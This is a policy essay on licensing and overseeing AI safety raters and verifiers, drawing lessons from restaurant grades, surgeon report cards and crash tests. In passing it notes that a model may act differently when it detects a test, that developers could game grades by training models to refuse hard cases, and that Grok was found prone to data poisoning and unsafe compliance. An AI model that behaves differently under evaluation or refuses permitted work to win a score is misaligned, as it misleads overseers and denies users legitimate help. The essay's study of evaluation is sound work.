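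The regulation has applied for only five months, so it is too early to know its effect on rating quality or market concentration. Raters will probably still disagree, because they can measure the same things differently, but the regulation should make the reasons easier to find. The lighter regime matters because the cost of authorisation could push small raters out of the market or into mergers.

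| Regime | Who needs permission | What the assessor discloses | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Only those who want the IVO designation | Methods, and changes in funding and governance | California's Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anyone acting as an IVO | Funding to the government; findings to the government and, redacted, to the public | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
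| US credit ratings | Only agencies that want official recognition | Methods and past performance | SEC |
| EU ESG ratings | Most commercial providers | Methods, data sources and what the rating measures | ESMA |

### Should private verifiers compete?

The idea behind IVOs comes partly from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy those regulators' services. A company could switch regulators but couldn't go without one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would need only enough expertise to judge the results.

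Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, proposed a voluntary variant in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that joined would receive protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The first version of SB 813 offered a similar exchange. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to join, but if the certifier were careless, victims could be left with neither good oversight nor the ability to sue.

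Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can amend a statute, and that the threat of revocation keeps verifiers honest. Speed is the best argument for the model. Gray Swan, for instance, launched its tracker without waiting for an agency to write a rule.

Competition helps only if verifiers win business by being accurate, but developers who choose their own verifier can shop for a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of lax regulators, but catastrophic failures may be too rare to reveal which regulators are lax. The Under Secretary would have to repeat assessments to find weak work, which requires much of the government expertise that the licensing model was supposed to make unnecessary.

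The market would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent. The arithmetic supports its doubts about competition. Suppose five developers each pay the same fee:

| Licensed IVOs | Clients per IVO | Income an IVO loses if one client leaves | Developers left unassessed if one IVO loses its licence |
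|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 33% or 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 5 |

If there were five IVOs, each would depend entirely on one developer. Having only one IVO would prevent developers from switching to another, but the government could hardly revoke its licence. Accounting has faced this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large firms. In 2005, US prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared losing another firm.

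A government assessor has drawbacks too. It may struggle to match the pay of AI companies, and an administration that wants American companies to win could pressure it. As a compromise, the government could license several private verifiers, assign them to developers itself, and pay them from a compulsory levy. Verifiers could still compete on methods, but they couldn't win work by pleasing developers.

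Another objection is about timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while the private market would take years to set up. Developers would have had a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed, and the licensing rules could take 180 days. The revised bill would let stronger state laws stand, which answers much of the complaint, but the federal duty would still not begin until an IVO qualified for a licence.

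Meanwhile, developers are choosing auditors without any of these rules. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's deadline for hiring external auditors falls a year before California has to publish its IVO criteria. The contracts companies sign now could become industry custom, which regulators may find hard to tighten later.

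The law must also ensure that auditors have records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and independent verification. The July bill would make developers and IVOs keep the material supporting each assessment for five years, but its verification section doesn't specify which test logs a developer must create. An IVO could therefore have full access to a company's files and still lack the logs it needs.

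Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive system on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the proposal includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Anthropic would be subject to the rules, but it already gives METR similar access, so it would have less to change than its competitors.

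### Matching the rule to the work

Licensing makes most sense for an auditor or IVO whose findings have legal force, because a poor report can then keep a dangerous model on the market. The law should give such an assessor a right of entry and bar it from selling other services to the company. It should also penalize reckless work, though the ratings agencies' refusal in 2010 suggests capping the penalties at a level that insurers will cover.

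Evaluators who test public models need protection from the companies that run them. Terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so a researcher who does this to expose a weakness can lose an account or be threatened with legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A statute could make that protection binding, but it would need conditions to stop criminals from posing as researchers.

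It is probably enough to require commercial raters to disclose their methods, funding and business ties. Under rules like the EU's, a regulator could require Gray Swan to disclose its partnership with Nvidia without having any influence over its scores.

A journalist or academic who publishes a comparison shouldn't need a licence. The cost could stop a university group from publishing, and an official who disliked the results could delay its application. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish opinions would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of impersonal investment newsletters didn't have to register as an investment adviser. The EU exempts ESG ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes.

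A rating can move between these categories when governments start to rely on it. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, partly because those rules guaranteed rating agencies business however poor their ratings were. If a state allowed its hospitals to use only models graded B or better on the Future of Life Institute's free index, the index would start to work like a licence, and keeping its individual grades confidential would be much harder to defend.

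## Who uses ratings and whether they change behaviour

A well-regulated rater can still have no effect if nobody uses its grades. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen transparency policies and concluded that such policies often fail because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who are supposed to use it. They describe a successful policy as a cycle:

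1. Users notice the information and understand it.
2. They make different choices because of it.
3. The company that disclosed it notices the change and understands the reason.
4. The company improves its product or practices.

The information has to become "embedded" in decisions, meaning that people routinely take it into account. The price on a tag is easily embedded because shoppers see it before they pay. A report of more than 100 pages on AI companies' safety practices won't be embedded unless somebody puts its findings where buyers already look.

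The cycle can break at any step. A hospital may understand a model's poor grade but be unable to switch because its records software supports only that model. If customers leave, the developer may assume they left for a lower price. In the chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, Fung and his co-authors expected information technology to help with every step but not to free disclosure from politics.

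### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade of A, B or C after each inspection. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card in the window, and others left the choice to the owner.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A grade raised revenue by 5.7% and a B by 0.7%, while a C lowered it by 1%. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3% with compulsory display and by 3.9% with voluntary display. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

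The whole cycle seemed to have worked, and *Full Disclosure* treated Los Angeles as a model. Nearly 30 other places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the fall in illness.

That finding hasn't held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. It found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit southern California before the cards were introduced. The original data began in 1995, so they captured the end of the outbreak but not its rise. In neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. The original method also produced the same apparent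 benefit when applied to the rest of southern California as if those counties had introduced cards.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. But cases in Los Angeles had been falling since 1995, three years before the cards were introduced, so the outbreak is a better explanation.

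Ho and his co-authors didn't re-examine the other two findings. The revenue result is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade at the door, because inspectors visited at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card served as a comparison group. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that hygiene scores rose because restaurants were cleaner, and not just because inspectors had become more generous. Without that evidence, more generous scoring could explain some of the rise.

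*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) covers more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and his co-authors direct, Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI developer's grade could likewise rise because its models became safer or because the rating panel became more lenient.

Leslie also thought grades would work less well for health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, than they had in Los Angeles (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Customers want different things from an insurer, and insurers might try to raise their grades even if the criteria were poor. AI raters face both problems.

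### Heart surgeons and the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors usually know more about a patient's condition than a database records. A surgeon could get a better score by operating more skilfully, but also by avoiding patients who were more likely to die than their records suggested.

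*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Bypass patients' average severity of illness, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away. This suggests that hospitals had changed whom they operated on. The paper also cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

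The report cards made sicker heart attack patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

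Other researchers had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care. But they had studied only the patients who received surgery, so they would have missed any harm to patients surgeons turned away. The less favourable result is more convincing because it comes from a comparison with other states and covers all heart attack patients.

An AI developer could avoid difficult cases too, by training its model to refuse them. Testing the model on harmless requests, as Anthropic recommends, would reveal this. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use is harder to deal with, because raters can't test that model without the developer's permission.

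### Crash tests and the untested side of the car

Car ratings provide the best evidence that companies improve their products in response to a grade. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American nonprofit, has rated cars since 1995. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. About 10% of the first cars it tested earned a "good" rating and 40% a "poor" one. By 2023 nearly every car it tested earned a "good" rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

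IIHS's researchers found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for the type and weight of the car and for drivers' characteristics. Careful drivers may still be more likely to choose a well-rated car, which would exaggerate the benefit. But the data included every kind of frontal crash, so the benefit is probably larger in the kind that the test imitates.

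IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives good reason to think that the improvement would not have happened without the ratings. The institute took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side, which it had never rated. Only one would have earned a good rating. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into a Toyota RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver's side. General advances in technology should have helped both sides, so the difference suggests that manufacturers had redesigned their cars for the test. IIHS began testing the passenger side in 2017, and nearly every car now does well in that test too.

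IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements to cars in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates in good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. IIHS attributes the whole rise to the tests, including any improvements that manufacturers would have made anyway, and it was assessing its own programme. The true number is probably lower, but could still be large.

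The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had advantages that AI raters lack. It could use crash-test dummies to measure likely injuries, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. It also had a steady income from insurers, who save money when fewer people are hurt.

### Who has used AI safety ratings

Journalists are the clearest users so far. Axios and others reported the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, and Axios published Mistral's objections to them. Such coverage gives companies a reason to care about a bad grade, but it doesn't show that any reader chose a different model.

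Most of the evidence about companies that buy AI is advice to them, not reports of what they do. eWeek suggested using the index to judge how well a vendor is run, and told procurement teams to ask vendors for current test results and an explanation of any major changes to their safety commitments. Some buyers may already do this without it becoming public, since companies rarely announce why they rejected a supplier.

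Governments have used safety tests when buying AI, but in the best-documented case, officials ran the tests themselves instead of using an outside rating. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for US federal agencies, agreed to offer them xAI's Grok after its testing team found that Grok 4 met its guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. FedScoop adds that an earlier deal had reportedly collapsed because of the chatbot's antisemitic posts.

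A GSA team later circulated a much more critical report to senior officials. It described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" when Grok ran without added safeguards, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Futurism reports that officials also thought Grok unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. The Pentagon nevertheless reportedly decided to let xAI into classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) challenged the decision in a letter to the defence secretary that March, citing concerns at GSA and the National Security Agency. The safety test results therefore reached decision-makers but didn't settle the outcome.

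Investors have used at least one AI benchmark in a campaign, though it measures accuracy, not catastrophic risk. In 2026 some Alphabet shareholders asked the board to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. A letter supporting the proposal cited the FACTS Leaderboard, which Google runs. In April 2026 the top-ranked model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an average accuracy of only 69%. The proposal won 9.3% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*. Alphabet's founders control about half the votes, so the result understates support among other shareholders. A separate proposal for board oversight of AI, promoted in SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), won 3.7%.

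Insurers may want AI safety ratings more than they use them. Freedman and Hadfield, who back the FRONTIER Act, claim that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risk. Car insurers have shown strong demand for ratings by giving the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) $600 million between 1999 and 2024, or about $23 million a year.

Regulators may need information that a company's overall grade can't give them. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 days after its release. At the time, Anthropic had the top grade in the institute's most recent index. A company can have better safety practices than its competitors and still release a model that officials consider too dangerous.

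People choosing an employer might get more from the details of the index than from its grades. For instance, according to the index, Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement that restricts what people can say about the company. Existing staff often have better evidence than any rater. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought there, according to the article in the AI Incident Database.

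### When other people bear the harm

Car buyers have a personal reason to care about crash ratings, because they will be in the car. Ratings have done less for people outside it. Euro NCAP, a European programme founded in 1997, rates how well cars protect both occupants and pedestrians. About ten years later, 97% of the 34 models it tested in a year earned four or five stars for protecting adult occupants. None earned four stars for protecting pedestrians, and 67% earned only two, according to Just Auto. Euro NCAP said this was because many manufacturers pursued the occupant scores to attract buyers and compromised on safety elsewhere.

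Four stars may have been harder to earn for pedestrian protection. But buyers could see both ratings from the same organisation, so the gap wasn't due to a lack of information.

American car safety ratings largely ignored pedestrians for decades. *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that pedestrian deaths rose by 51% between 2001 and 2021 while deaths among vehicle occupants fell. Ratings are only one possible influence on those trends. The regulator decided in 2024 to assess pedestrian protection, partly because Congress required it, and planned to start with 2026 models. Shepardson (2025) reports in *NHTSA Delays New Car Rating Updates for One Year at Industry Request* that it then postponed the change for a year at carmakers' request. The carmakers complained, fairly, that the regulator hadn't published its test procedures,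 but they had far more reason to follow the details than any individual pedestrian did.

Buyers of AI models have even less reason to pay for other people's safety. In an invented example, a hospital can choose between two models. The safer one would prevent $50,000 of ordinary errors a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in a million, which is worth $100,000 a year to the public.

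| | Ordinary errors | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm prevented | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Share that would fall on the hospital | 100% | 0.001% |
| Most the hospital would pay to prevent it | $50,000 | $1 |

The public gains twice as much from the reduction in misuse, but the hospital would pay 50,000 times as much to avoid the errors. Even the $1 is too high, because it is based on the assumption that the hospital's choice removes the riskier model from the market. In practice, a criminal could still use that model after the hospital switched, and the switch would only slightly reduce the developer's revenue.

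Raters who sell to buyers of AI systems will find more demand for tests of reliability, data leaks and prompt injection than for tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Liability, insurance, procurement rules and reputation are among the things that can increase demand for the weapons tests.

Liability would make developers pay for harm to others. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. These suits give developers a reason to prevent a specific harm with identifiable victims. Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, at least 80% of the loss would fall on other people. Victims might also struggle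 to prove that an attacker couldn't have succeeded without the model.

Insurance is weak against catastrophes for a similar reason, and insurers' priorities may not match the public's. Car insurance often pays for injuries to pedestrians, yet all five tests in IIHS's estimate of lives saved measure how well a vehicle protects the people inside it.

Governments can use procurement rules to refuse models that endanger the public, even if those models wouldn't harm the agency buying them. But the Pentagon's decision on Grok suggests that an agency can ignore another agency's warnings if it badly wants a product. A binding minimum standard would be harder to ignore than an internal report, as long as officials couldn't easily waive it.

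Concern for reputation can influence a developer even when its customers don't bear the harm, but it works best when the public can see the fault. Everyone could see Grok's antisemitic posts, and xAI reportedly lost a federal deal because of them, though it soon got another. A model that would help a bioterrorist may not damage its developer's reputation until somebody uses it that way. Before then, the damage would come only if people believed a rater's warning about something that hadn't happened.

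All four could help, but legislators shouldn't expect buyers' demand to pay for tests of catastrophic risk. Legislators can fund those tests directly or require them, as Congress did for pedestrian protection. Euro NCAP's experience suggests that publishing the results may not be enough and that legislators may also need to set a minimum standard.

### How developers have responded to grades

Developers have become more willing to take part in the AI Safety Index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies initially showed little or no interest, but five of the nine companies answered the latest survey. Tegmark said this "shows that they care" and that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He didn't give Axios an example of a decision that had changed, and he has an interest in the index's success.

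Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered the survey but also retreated from their pledges to pause development. Participation is therefore a poor sign of whether a company will keep a promise when doing so could mean losing its position in the market, because answering a survey only takes some staff time.

Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. A better grade is unlikely to make up for what a company would lose by stopping alone, and it can't create an agreement among all of them.

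The retreat doesn't prove that the index had no effect, because without it the companies might have weakened their pledges sooner or further. But the companies lost little in the index by weakening them. The top three companies' scores barely fell, and Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+. Improvements in other areas may have offset the weaker pledges, which is a drawback of combining many practices in one grade.

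Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is equally hard to interpret. The institute credits it with publishing a more detailed safety framework, but Meta may have done so mainly because legal deadlines were approaching.

Companies may also find it easier to dismiss a poor grade from a critic than one from a rater with no position on AI risk or open-weight models. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Mistral objected to how the index treats open-weight models and told Axios that outside scrutiny of such models is a check on the power of a few companies.

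Raters could make the effects of their work easier to measure. Jin and Leslie could measure what changed in Los Angeles because the county had inspected restaurants for years before it issued grade cards. A new AI rater could create a similar baseline by grading companies privately for one edition before publishing anything. An existing rater could compare practices that the law requires with practices that only its index rewards, such as publishing the standing instructions a developer gives its model. If companies improved only where the law required it, the grades probably weren't the cause.

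IIHS's passenger-side crash tests suggest another method. A rater could secretly score a few practices and compare the results with scores on the practices it publishes. Companies that improved only on the published practices would probably be responding to the rating. With nine companies the comparison would be rough, but it would be better evidence of the rating's effect than the number of surveys the companies return.
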